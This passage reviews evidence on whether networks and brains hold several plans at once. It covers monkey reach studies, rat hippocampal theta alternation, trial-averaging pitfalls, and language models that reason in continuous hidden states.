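Solvers produce a whole path, whereas an agent in a maze chooses one move at a time. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with reinforcement learning to look for cheese. They found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went.

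This is causal evidence that the agent represents a *goal*, which is different from representing a route. An agent that follows a distance field would respond the same way, because moving the goal changes where the field leads, even though the agent never stored a path to either place. Even a goal channel active at two squares would show two possible destinations but not how the agent would reach them. The path channels in the Sokoban network provide stronger evidence because they represent the moves themselves.

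## Recordings from animals, and how averaging can imitate parallel plans

Neuroscientists have a version of this dispute that predates the networks described so far. When an animal sees two possible movements and doesn't yet know which one it will need, its brain might prepare both, or it might prepare one and switch later if needed. Recordings from monkeys and rats support both answers. They also show how easily an average over many trials can look like two simultaneous plans when each trial contained only one.

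### Two reach signals in premotor cortex

Much of the evidence comes from the dorsal premotor cortex, a brain area that helps to plan arm movements. Many neurons there have a preferred direction, meaning that they fire most before a reach in that direction. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, showed monkeys two possible targets, then a cue that identified the correct one. Of the directionally tuned cells involved in the task, 43% fired if one of the two targets was near their preferred direction. Together, they produced two lasting signals at once, one for each reach. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other one shrank.

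Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the two reaches compete until one is eliminated, much as the two equal routes did in the Sokoban network.

But experiments of this kind used single electrodes, which pick up only a few neurons at a time, so researchers had to combine many trials to reconstruct the activity of a population. *Motor planning under uncertainty* points out that the combined data would look the same whether the monkey planned for both targets at once or planned for one target on some trials and the other on the rest.

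### How single plans add up to two

Suppose a readout gives 1 if a run contains a plan and 0 if it doesn't. Of 25 runs, 18 contain only plan A and 7 contain only plan B. The averages are 18/25 = 0.72 for A and 7/25 = 0.28 for B, which looks like a leader with a weaker rival. More data won't correct this impression, since 1,800 runs with A and 700 with B give the same averages. What helps is to multiply the two values within each run before averaging:

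| What the 25 runs contain | Average of A | Average of B | Average of A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A in 18 runs, only B in 7 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| A at 0.72 and B at 0.28 in every run | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The product requires both values from the same run, which is what recordings from one neuron at a time can't provide.

Cisek and Kalaska tested whether the monkeys were picking one target at random instead of planning both reaches. For a neuron that prefers reaches to the right, they measured how often its activity on left/right trials exceeded its median activity on trials with targets at right angles to that axis, such as up/down. If the monkey picks one target at random, the neuron's activity should be above the median when the monkey plans to go right and below it when the monkey plans to go left, so it should exceed the median on about 50% of trials. If the monkey plans both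 reaches, the figure should approach 100%.

Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, showed that this test misses another kind of guessing. They built artificial data from trials on which the monkey had seen only one target and so had only one reach to plan. To imitate random guesses, they relabelled half of the trials in each direction as if the opposite target had been correct. The test gave about 50%, as it should. To imitate a monkey with a favourite target in each pair, they discarded all trials in four of the eight directions and then relabelled half of the rest. The results were strongly skewed towards 100%, although no trial contained two plans.

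A neuron that prefers the favourite target fires strongly on every trial with that pair, whichever target turns out to be correct. The test probably excludes most of the neurons that might offset this, which prefer the neglected target and stay quiet on the same trials. It keeps only neurons whose preferred axis on two-target trials lies within 30° of their preferred direction on one-target trials, and a neuron that is quiet on left/right trials will seem to prefer some other axis.

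### Reading one trial at a time

Dekleva and colleagues then looked at single trials. They implanted 96-electrode arrays in two monkeys, C and M, and recorded between 108 and 154 neurons at once. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of the centre for 750 to 1,000 milliseconds, then vanished for 250 to 500 milliseconds. One target reappeared briefly as the cue, then both were visible again and a tone signalled the monkey to move. Other trials had only one target throughout. About 10% of trials had two targets and no cue, so the monkey had to choose for itself.

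When Dekleva and colleagues averaged over the two-target trials, they also found the apparent double signal, and their data passed the older test for dual plans. To analyze single trials, they compressed the activity of all neurons at each moment into a state of ten numbers. The states from one-target trials gave them a cluster for each of the eight directions. They then calculated how close any new state was to each cluster, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one-target trials, this method identified the planned direction from activity during the blank period with 97% accuracy in monkey C and 98% in monkey M.

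Unlike softmax shares, these proximities don't have to add up to one, so both can be high if the monkey plans two reaches and both can be low if it has no clear plan. From the proximities p and q to the two targets on offer, Dekleva and colleagues calculated a *dual representation index*:

index = √((p² + q²)/2) × ((p + q)/max(p, q) − 1)

The second factor equals the smaller proximity divided by the larger. Some invented values show how the index behaves:

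| p | q | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | one plan |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | two equal plans |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no clear plan |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | a strong plan and a faint rival |

The researchers simulated three models of the blank period to check that the method could detect two plans. In the *dual-target* model, each neuron responds to both ends of its preferred axis, as Cisek and Kalaska had reported. In the *averaged-plan* model, each neuron fires at the average of its rates for the two single targets. The *stay-or-switch* model allows only one plan at a time. States from the first two models mostly lay close to both clusters, while those from the stay-or-switch model looked just like states from one-target trials.

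| Share of states with an index above 0.2 | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Real one-target trials | 3% | 1% |
| Simulated dual-target and averaged-plan states | 84% | 87% |
| Real two-target trials | 6% | 3% |

The real two-target trials looked far more like one-target trials than like either simulation of dual planning, even when the researchers used only the neurons whose averages had most strongly suggested dual plans.

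The result is strong evidence against two equally developed plans in these recordings. It is weaker evidence against a leading plan with a weak rival, which reweighting predicts for much of a run. Both simulated dual models weight the two targets equally and contain no noise. As the invented example with 0.80 and 0.20 shows, a faint rival can leave the index below the threshold. Dekleva and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the one-target data. The share above 0.2 was also two to three times as high on two-target trials as on one-target trials. That might reflect a few moments with two plans, or just moments when the monkey was switching between plans.

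### Favourite targets and returning plans

The monkeys did favour one target of each pair. On average, 75% of their early planning went to that target and 25% to the other, almost the same split as in the example with 25 runs. In one session, 88% of the activity during the blank period on left/right trials indicated a reach to the right, and the monkey went right on 11 of 16 trials when it could choose freely between the two targets. The preferences changed between sessions, so they probably didn't arise because some directions were easier to reach.

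Earlier recordings had already shown differences between single trials that averaging would blend together. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, trained a decoder on trials with one viable target and applied it to free choices. Usually the monkey settled on a target quickly and kept to it. Sometimes the neural activity first indicated one choice and then the other, and sometimes no clear plan formed for a while.

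The errors in Dekleva and colleagues' experiment are also relevant to what happens to a rejected plan. Monkey C reached for the wrong target on 16% of trials and monkey M on 27%. On most of these trials, the monkey either kept its first plan in spite of the cue, or switched to the correct plan and then went back to the first one when the tone sounded, even though the recordings no longer showed it. Dekleva and colleagues suggest that another brain area may have influenced the choice, or that the premotor cortex itself resists leaving its initial plan. Either way, finding only one plan in the recorded neurons doesn't prove that the rest of the brain had discarded the other.

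Dekleva and colleagues don't claim that the premotor cortex is incapable of holding two plans. Their task required no memorization and put the monkeys under little time pressure, so planning one reach and switching if necessary was a good strategy. Dual plans might also develop after long training on a two-target task, though the researchers doubt that an ability acquired only through overtraining would be typical of normal decisions.

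### Evidence for parallel plans since then

Suriya-Arunroj and Gail (2019) defend parallel plans in *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process*. They argue that the task in the 2018 study did not encourage dual planning, and that only one of its two monkeys provided strong evidence for single plans. In their own task, two arrowheads marked which two of four reaches were possible, and the size of each arrowhead showed how likely that reach was, with odds ranging from 6:0 to 0:6. The monkey learned only at the end which reach was correct, so committing early was risky.

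They recorded 561 neurons in the premotor cortex and 517 in a parietal area that also plans reaches. Most neurons tuned to the planned reach responded to the odds in one of two ways. "Up-regulating" neurons fired more as their preferred reach became more likely than the alternative, while "down-regulating" neurons fired less as the opposite reach became more likely. At even odds, down-regulating neurons were active whenever their preferred reach was one of the two options, so as a group they represented both.

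Suriya-Arunroj and Gail reject the idea that trial averaging explains this. Random guessing fits poorly, because it should make each neuron's firing both rise and fall with the odds, and few neurons did both. But a monkey with favourite directions could produce both groups of neurons. If it always planned to go right at even odds, right-preferring neurons would already be at their maximum and could only fall, while left-preferring neurons would be near their minimum and could only rise. The averaged firing rates alone don't exclude this explanation, which predicts that down-regulating neurons should mostly prefer the monkey's favourite directions.

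In *Population coding of conditional probability distributions in dorsal premotor cortex* (Glaser, Perich and colleagues, 2018), from the same laboratory as the single-plan result, monkeys reached for a series of targets at nearly random places. Because the workspace had borders, a hand on the right would probably have to move left next. Before the next target appeared, 13% of the 770 premotor neurons reflected which directions were likely, and the summed activity of the population closely followed the probabilities. The researchers also decoded single reaches and concluded that the activity represents a distribution on each one. This is compatible with the result of Dekleva and colleagues, because a distribution with one broad peak can express uncertainty about a single direction, whereas representing two opposite targets requires two separate peaks.

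Measurements of people's movements have not settled whether they prepare several movements at once. In *Three-dimensional reach trajectories as a probe of real-time decision-making*, Gallivan and Chapman (2014) describe experiments in which people had to start moving within 325 milliseconds, before they knew which of several targets was correct. Their hands set off towards the middle of the possible targets, and Gallivan and Chapman take this as a sign that people prepare several reaches at once. Wong and Haith (2017) argue in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* that people make a single plan suited to the uncertainty. Aiming for the middle is sensible if they will have to correct the movement anyway.

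In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements* (Gallivan, Barton and colleagues, 2015), people started reaching only after they knew the target. Even then, their reaches contained components of the movement that the other target would have required. The researchers say this can only happen if people fully specify both movements in advance. This is better evidence for parallel plans than the reaches towards the middle, but a compromise prepared before the cue might have a similar effect.

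### Paths that take turns

Rats approaching a fork in a maze provide a third possibility. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, which each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. By comparing the current firing of many such cells with their usual places, researchers can decode a location from moment to moment, and sometimes that location is ahead of the animal. In *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) note that a cell's "place" is an average over many runs, and that its firing can vary a lot from one run to the next.

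Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded place cells while rats ran towards a choice between a left and a right arm. Hippocampal activity follows the theta rhythm, which has about eight cycles per second. In some periods, the location decoded from their activity was in the left arm during one cycle, in the right arm during the next, and then in the left arm again. A rat running at 50 centimetres per second covers about six centimetres in one cycle.

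A readout that averages over half a second would combine four cycles and give a value of 0.5 for both arms. This is the same error as with the 25 runs, but it occurs within a single run, so looking at runs one by one doesn't prevent it. The readout also has to be faster than the alternation.

If each cycle were a coin toss between left and right, four in a row would alternate one time in eight. Kay and colleagues therefore compared the real data with copies in which they had shuffled the order of the cycles. Alternation over at least four cycles was more common in the real data (P = 0.0034), and 93 of the 141 periods of alternation they found were individually unlikely to have occurred by chance. The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn, so the alternation doesn't show which option the rat was closer to choosing. It doesn't fit reweighting neatly either, since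 each path disappears from the decoded activity every other cycle and would have to be stored elsewhere in the meantime.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the two arms are candidate plans. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from rats looking for food in an open arena with no fork. They decoded locations mainly from the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. In each theta cycle, the decoded location tended to sweep outwards from the rat, about 24° to one side of its head direction, then to the other side in the next cycle. Of sets of three successive sweeps, 79.8% alternated, compared with 61.1% after shuffling. The sweeps also reached places the rat had never visited and could not get to, and they continued during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues interpret them as a general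 way of sampling the surroundings.

Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested whether such sweeps could produce what Kay and colleagues had seen. They simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with sweeps 20° to the left and right in alternate cycles. The simulated sweeps went straight through the walls into areas with no track. But the decoder could only output locations on the track, so it assigned the sweeps to the left and right arms in turn. The output therefore looked like a comparison between the two paths, even though the simulation contained no information about them.

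Nakano and colleagues then examined real recordings from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. The two areas alternated together, even on the way back, when the correct turn was fixed, and at corners where the rat could only go one way. They conclude that the alternation does not specifically reflect planning. Kay and colleagues, however, found that cells skipped cycles more often on the way to the fork than on the way back, which could mean that the upcoming choice matters. The maze's geometry could also explain the difference, because sweeps to either side land near an arm only on the way to the fork.

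### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network at every tick of every run, so they don't need to pool runs to get a clear signal. They often pool them anyway to summarize results, as with the average error curves that hid sudden jumps on individual Sudoku puzzles. A network without built-in randomness always produces the same activations for the same board, so averaging can mislead only when it combines different boards.

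A network can also be biased toward one move, as the Sokoban network was toward "down" on the level with two equal routes. If researchers reflected that level across its diagonal, "down" would belong to the other route. Averaging over the original and reflected levels would then show both routes at half strength, even at a tick when each run contained only one.

Rapid alternation would be easy to miss in a network that computes three ticks per move. If the network alternated between two plans at every tick, a readout of only the last tick of each move would show a change of plan at every move, and a readout averaged over the ticks would show both plans at once. None of the Sokoban studies reports such alternation, but reading each tick separately would be enough to check for it.

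One ambiguity from the reaching experiments is less serious in Sokoban. An arm can aim between two targets, so activity halfway between two plans might represent a single compromise, but no single push of a box is a compromise between "down" and "right". The problem with the decoder in the simulated maze applies equally to networks. If a probe can only output routes on the board, it will output a route for any activity, whether or not the network represents one.

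## Language models that reason in hidden states

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to reason without writing out their steps, by passing a vector of numbers from one step to the next. Such a vector could contain several lines of thought. Small networks trained from scratch on graph puzzles seem to carry several candidates forward at once. The evidence that ordinary language models do this is much weaker, and reweighting of candidates would explain the evidence behind the clearest claim of hidden backtracking just as well.

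### Feeding the hidden state back

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has an *embedding*, a vector that serves as its input. From the text so far, the model computes a final hidden state h and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token and continues from there. When a model writes out intermediate steps this way before answering, researchers call the text a *chain of thought*. In a *continuous chain of thought*, the model never picks a token:

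ordinary: next input = embedding of the chosen token

continuous: next input = h

If a model gives one branch of a problem a probability of 55% and another 45%, ordinary written reasoning passes on only the branch the model picks, while a hidden state may retain both. The best-known method for reasoning in hidden states is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its training replaces written steps with hidden ones in stages. The only feedback comes from the tokens the model writes afterwards, so the hidden vectors have no direct training target.

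### One vector for every node reached

The two-layer network in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, which decides which of two nodes is reachable, works as follows. The prompt lists the connections in the graph, each followed by a marker. The first layer copies the two nodes of each connection to its marker. The second layer compares the current vector with the node where each connection begins, and if the vector contains that node, it adds the node where the connection ends. A last step removes noise and gives all remaining nodes equal weight. After c steps, the vector is

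t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c)

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings are at right angles to each other, so multiplying t_c by u_v (an inner product) recovers the weight of node v alone. In the small maze with one fork, with every connection leading away from S, the vector develops like this:

| Steps | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each | Weight of G |
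|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | S, F | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | S, F, A1, B1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | S, F, A1, B1, A2, B2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 4 | S, F, A1, B1, A2, B2, G | 0.38 | 0.38 |

To answer, the network picks whichever of the two candidate destinations has more weight.

The vector contains only the nodes, without the routes that connect them. If A1 led to B2 and B1 led to A2, the table would not change, even though the route to G would now run through A1. Only the list of connections in the prompt distinguishes the two mazes. The construction therefore keeps both branches of a search without specifying which nodes belong to the same branch, much like the distance fields in the maze solvers. All nodes also have equal weight and none ever drops out, so there is no leading candidate that could be displaced.

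Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on ProsQA, a set of made-up logic puzzles ("every dax is a wug") that amount to finding a path through a graph. The model solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts, but only about 75% with a written chain of thought. A 12-layer model with a written chain of thought solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

To find out what the vectors contained, the researchers took the inner product of each one with every node's embedding, which requires no trained probe. Nodes within reach scored higher than the rest, nodes at the edge of the search scored higher still, and nodes on the correct path scored highest. The network's attention, which measures how strongly it draws on each connection, followed the same order. At the fourth step, the average attention score was 0.12 for connections out of reach, 0.61 for those that start at the edge of the search,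 and 2.23 for those on the correct path.

The trained network seems to hold one strong candidate and several weaker ones, as reweighting requires. But these figures pool many puzzles and could hide differences between individual runs. Zhu and colleagues do not report a weaker candidate overtaking the strongest one.

### Why training produces the mixture

The network learned to keep other possible paths even though it had seen only one correct path per puzzle. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a single quantity, μ, which measures how strongly the network extends the search along connections from nodes it has already reached. At μ = 0 the network can't search at all, and when μ is very large, nodes with many incoming connections crowd out the rest.

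Suppose two new nodes, X and Y, are equally far from the start, but X has two incoming connections and Y has one. If every node already in the vector has weight λ, X scores 2μλ and Y scores μλ. After a softmax, X is e^(μλ) times as likely as Y, which is about 2.7 times for μλ = 1 and 148 times for μλ = 5. At the higher value, the network has in effect discarded Y only because fewer connections lead to it.

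During training, μ changes in proportion to

d − F(μ)

where d is the number of connections into the correct next node from nodes already reached, and F(μ) is the average of that number over all nodes, weighted by the network's current predictions. F rises with μ. Unless the correct node happens to have the most incoming connections, F eventually equals d and μ stops growing. If Y is on the correct path, for example, a network that always bet on X would be wrong, and training pushes μ back down. The network ends up spreading its weight because it can't yet tell which branch leads to the destination.

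The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the first layer already works. The trained network's preference for connections at the edge of the search levelled off after about 125 passes through the training data, as the theory predicts. The preference also carried over to the third and fourth steps before the network had trained on more than two steps. *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) extends the analysis to networks with several layers.

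Another option is to train for the mixture directly, as *MUX* (2026) does by giving each hidden step an explicit target that combines several tokens. One such step can carry out a whole round of breadth-first search.

### Counting reasoning chains

These results come from small networks on artificial graphs. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Deng, Pang and colleagues tried to count how many reasoning chains the hidden steps support in a language model that solves maths problems. Their models feed back a weighted mixture of word embeddings at each step instead of the raw hidden state, because the mixture is closer to the inputs used in the model's original training. A model with 1 billion weights averaged 55.8% on four sets of school-level problems with about 10 hidden steps per problem, compared with 53.8% for written reasoning with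 about 57 tokens per problem.

Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each test problem and removed near-duplicates. For each solution, they checked how much probability the model's hidden steps gave to the tokens at the corresponding place in that solution. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the steps and passed the averages through a softmax, which gave each solution a share P. The effective number of chains is

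N = exp(−sum of P × ln P)

N is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares. On average, N was roughly three to four. Deng and colleagues treat any N above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They say 1.7 corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30, but their formula gives 1.84 for that split.

The measure has the normalisation problem that affects all softmax shares. If the hidden steps give two solutions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 throughout, their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so N is 1.89. With probabilities of 0.006 and 0.003, the shares and N are practically the same, although the model now gives hardly any probability to either solution. Four solutions with equal, negligible probabilities would give N = 4. Alternative solutions to one problem also share many of their numbers, so a hidden step that represents "16" may count towards all of them.

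A high N therefore shows that the model doesn't clearly favour one of the written solutions over the others. Showing that it follows several would also require the absolute probabilities and, ideally, the value of N for a model known to follow only one chain. The threshold of 1.7 comes from a calculation, not from such a comparison.

### Removing the hidden steps

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) used a more direct test in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, deleting the hidden steps and checking whether the model still got the answer. They used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA. All four models had already been trained on ordinary text. They also trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on a simpler version of the puzzles with only 40 tokens.

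| Model | With hidden steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Eight layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |

No fine-tuned model lost more than one percentage point. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded the hidden steps, the final answer dominated from the start. They conclude that these models find the answer in a single pass while reading the question and then copy it from step to step. In the networks trained from scratch, the correct next node had the highest probability at each intermediate step, but other neighbouring nodes kept a substantial share of the probability.

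Without its hidden steps, the two-layer network's accuracy dropped to 13.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between each puzzle's two answers. It must often have named a node that wasn't one of the two options, perhaps because it had learned to name an earlier node on the path when it had taken fewer steps. In a repeat with three training runs, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 30.9% on average. The network therefore depends on its hidden steps, but so would one that followed a single path. The evidence that it considers several candidates is the probability left on the other neighbours.

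Deleting the steps is most informative for the fine-tuned models, where it rules out an important role for anything in the fed-back vectors. These models could still search in parallel within the single pass that finds the answer, a possibility Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not examine.

Networks that first learned written solutions to the puzzles, and only then continuous ones, still kept several candidates, so prior training on written reasoning doesn't explain the difference by itself. Size doesn't explain it either, since a network with the depth and width of GPT-2, trained from scratch, also relied on its hidden steps. But width did matter, since with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer, the hidden steps raised accuracy by less than three points, however many layers the network had. This fits the construction by Zhu and colleagues, which needs a separate direction for every node so that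 the network can read each weight in the mixture independently.

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which Coconut and a related method, CODI, did not benefit from seeing additional valid solutions to the same problem during training. This also suggests that these fine-tuned models do not hold several solutions at once, since a model that could might be expected to use the additional ones. However, the models may have learned to hold several solutions without gaining anything from it.

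### Soft thinking

*Soft thinking* needs no further training. At each step, the model takes its probabilities for the next token and feeds back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

If the model is undecided between two tokens, a mixture of both goes into the next step. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested whether both tokens affect the model's next predictions. They had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, solve competition maths problems and collected its predictions at nearly a million steps. Where the model was undecided, they ran the next step separately with the mixture, with only the most likely token, and with only the runner-up. The mixture's predictions were usually nearly the same as those from the most likely token alone, and often differed from the runner-up's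 by almost the maximum possible amount.

Wu and colleagues also mixed two words that lead to different continuations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The model's intermediate predictions reflected both words in the first two or three layers, but in later layers the stronger word's predictions took over and the weaker word's faded. So the model briefly represents both continuations within a single step and settles on one before it produces the next input. This resembles the two equal routes in the Sokoban network, except that Wu and colleagues don't identify the connections responsible and chose in advance which word would be stronger.

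Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared soft and ordinary tokens in the same model and found that their hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But the mixtures they tested had an average entropy of only 0.18, which for two tokens corresponds to weights of roughly 95.5% and 4.5%. Most comparisons were therefore between an ordinary token and a mixture made up almost entirely of that token. Many of the more evenly weighted mixtures combined prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, rather than alternative plans. The mixtures of 0.6 and 0.4 are better evidence because the second token had enough weight to plausibly affect the outcome.

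Soft thinking didn't help performance much either. On eight tests, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek averaged 72.1% with it, close to the 71.6% it got by always choosing the most likely token. Ordinary random sampling gave 78.5%. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the mixtures, the average rose to 79.6%. The noise lets separate runs take different paths, which is different from a single run following several paths at once.

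### Do these studies measure the same thing?

They use "superposition" for rather different findings:

| Study | Model | What counts as evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Two layers, from scratch, graph puzzles | Weight of each node in the hidden vector | Several branches, most weight on the correct one |
| Deng and colleagues | Language models fine-tuned on mixtures of words, maths | Overlap with alternative written solutions | Three to four chains |
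| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Fine-tuned and from-scratch models, graph puzzles | Node probabilities, and accuracy without hidden steps | Several candidates only in models trained from scratch |
| Wu and colleagues | Language models without further training | Effect of the runner-up on the next prediction | Most likely word dominates |

This comparison resolves most of the apparent disagreement. Zhu and colleagues trained their network from scratch, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also find several candidates in networks trained that way. Soft thinking gives a model a kind of input it never learned to use, so the failure of soft thinking is weak evidence about models that did learn to use such input.

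Findings on fine-tuned language models still conflict. Deng and colleagues find several chains in the hidden steps of their models, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find that Coconut models don't need the hidden steps. The training methods and tasks differ, so both could be right. Applying the deletion test to the models of Deng and colleagues would help, because a hidden step's overlap with several solutions matters little if the model doesn't use that step.

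The definitions of superposition are also easy to meet. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define it as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. An ordinary language model meets this definition whenever it gives several next words substantial probability, since its final hidden state determines those probabilities. To count as parallel plans, the alternatives must also persist into later steps and affect them, and each must include more than the next word. Only the graph networks trained from scratch come close, and they keep track of nodes rather than routes.

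### Reversals in a looped language model

The clearest claim of hidden backtracking concerns a different kind of model, Huginn, which Cui and Ye studied. This language model has 3.5 billion weights and processes the same text repeatedly before writing anything. Two layers read the text, a block of four layers then runs as many times as the researchers choose, and two more layers turn the result into word probabilities. Each pass through the block is a tick, as in the Sokoban network.

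The number of passes varied at random during training, so the output layers learned to work with the hidden state after any number of passes. Cui and Ye could therefore decode an answer after each pass without fitting a probe. Each decoded answer is exactly what the model would have answered if it had stopped at that pass.

They wrote 260 questions on facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, each with four possible answers. Every question came in a normal version, an easy version with obviously unrelated wrong answers, and a version without a correct answer. They ran each one for 30 passes, with the answers in 25 different random orders.

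When the model is asked what starfish are, no answer clearly leads at first, then "fish" leads, and finally "echinoderm" does. Cui and Ye count this kind of change as a reversal only if the abandoned answer and the final one each lead for at least three passes in a row. By that rule, 32% of cases with the normal answers contained a reversal. The abandoned answer was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72% of these reversals, the next closest in 22% and the least close in 6%.

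The 72% should be compared with a chance level of 33%, not the 25% that Cui and Ye use for four options, because the three figures add up to 100% and cover only the three wrong answers. The pattern is still strong. The total also means the table contains no case in which the model abandoned the correct answer. Either this never happened, or Cui and Ye left such cases out, which would make reversals look more useful than they are.

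In 52% of reversals, the model switched to the correct answer. Cui and Ye report that cases with a reversal had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. If each of these cases contained one reversal, accuracy was 52% in those cases and about 39% in the rest. (This treats the 34% as a relative difference, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put the rest at 18%, which is worse than guessing.) The comparison doesn't show that reversing made the model more accurate, since the two groups contain different questions.

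### Why reweighting predicts the same reversals

If the model quickly identifies which answers resemble the question but takes longer to retrieve facts about starfish, the score for "fish" rises early and levels off, while the score for "echinoderm" keeps rising. The scores below are invented, and the other two answers stay at zero.

| Pass | Score of "fish" | Score of "echinoderm" | Probability of "fish" | Probability of "echinoderm" |
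|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

"Fish" leads for three passes and "echinoderm" for the last three, so the switch counts as backtracking under Cui and Ye's rule. But the score of "fish" never falls, and the model has not detected an error, withdrawn anything or returned to an earlier choice.

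The same account explains the rest of their results. The abandoned answer tends to be the one most similar to the question because similarity takes effect first. When the wrong answers are unrelated, the correct answer has no early favourite to overtake, so the probabilities settle sooner. When there is no correct answer, no option slowly overtakes the others, and the probabilities stay spread out, as Cui and Ye found. Commit-and-undo can explain these results too, if the model picks the most similar answer, checks it and rejects it. The experiment includes no intervention that would distinguish between the two explanations.

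Their evidence that the model searches longer on harder questions has a similar limit. They count exploration as finished once the probabilities barely change for three passes in a row. By this measure, the normal questions took 54% more passes than the easy ones. (They describe this in the abstract as a 54% shorter search on easy questions, but the reduction is about 35%.) Probabilities can keep changing because the model examines several answers in turn, or because it accumulates information slowly.

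The task also makes backtracking hard to identify. All four answers remain in the prompt, so the model never has to build or delete one, and an answer such as "echinoderm" is not a sequence of steps the model could retrace.

### One run or 25?

It is also unclear whether single runs reversed. Cui and Ye state that all their results are averages over the 25 answer orders, and their published starfish curves are such averages. They report that 32% of "instances" contained a reversal, but they don't define an instance. If it is one question in one order, the normal version had 6,500 instances, of which about 2,080 reversed. If it is a question's average curve, there were 260 instances, of which about 83 reversed.

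The difference matters because an average can reverse when no single run does. Suppose the model commits to "fish" by pass 5 in 10 of the 25 orders and never changes. In the other 15, it gives each answer 25% until it commits to "echinoderm" at pass 10. At pass 5, the average is 55% for "fish" and 15% for "echinoderm". At pass 10, it is 40% and 60%. The leading answer in the average switches from "fish" to "echinoderm", although each run commits to only one answer.

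This problem doesn't arise if Cui and Ye counted reversals in each run and then averaged the counts, but their description is ambiguous. They could resolve the ambiguity by publishing the share of single runs that reverse, and they must already have the data.

### Continuations the model doesn't take

Some researchers have looked for alternatives in models that write ordinary text. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied tasks such as finding a path, where several answers can be correct but the model gives only one. They trained a separate network to compress the model's hidden states into a small set of codes. They then measured the *mutual information* between pairs of codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

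I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information between two variables is zero if they are independent, because p(a, b) then equals p(a) × p(b). Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the hidden states before the answer retained information about correct paths that the model did not go on to write. They compared these paths with decoys to check that the information was specific to valid alternatives. The amount of information retained depended on the task's difficulty and the model's quality.

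The calculation needs many examples, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that it describes the model only on average. It can't show that the hidden state on any particular problem contained two complete paths. The information may also come from the problem itself. A model that stores a map of a maze has information about every path through it, whether or not it has considered any of them. *Before the Choice* (2026) distinguishes this case from those in which the model works out where the alternatives lead or the decoder learned to reconstruct them. All three can be true at once.

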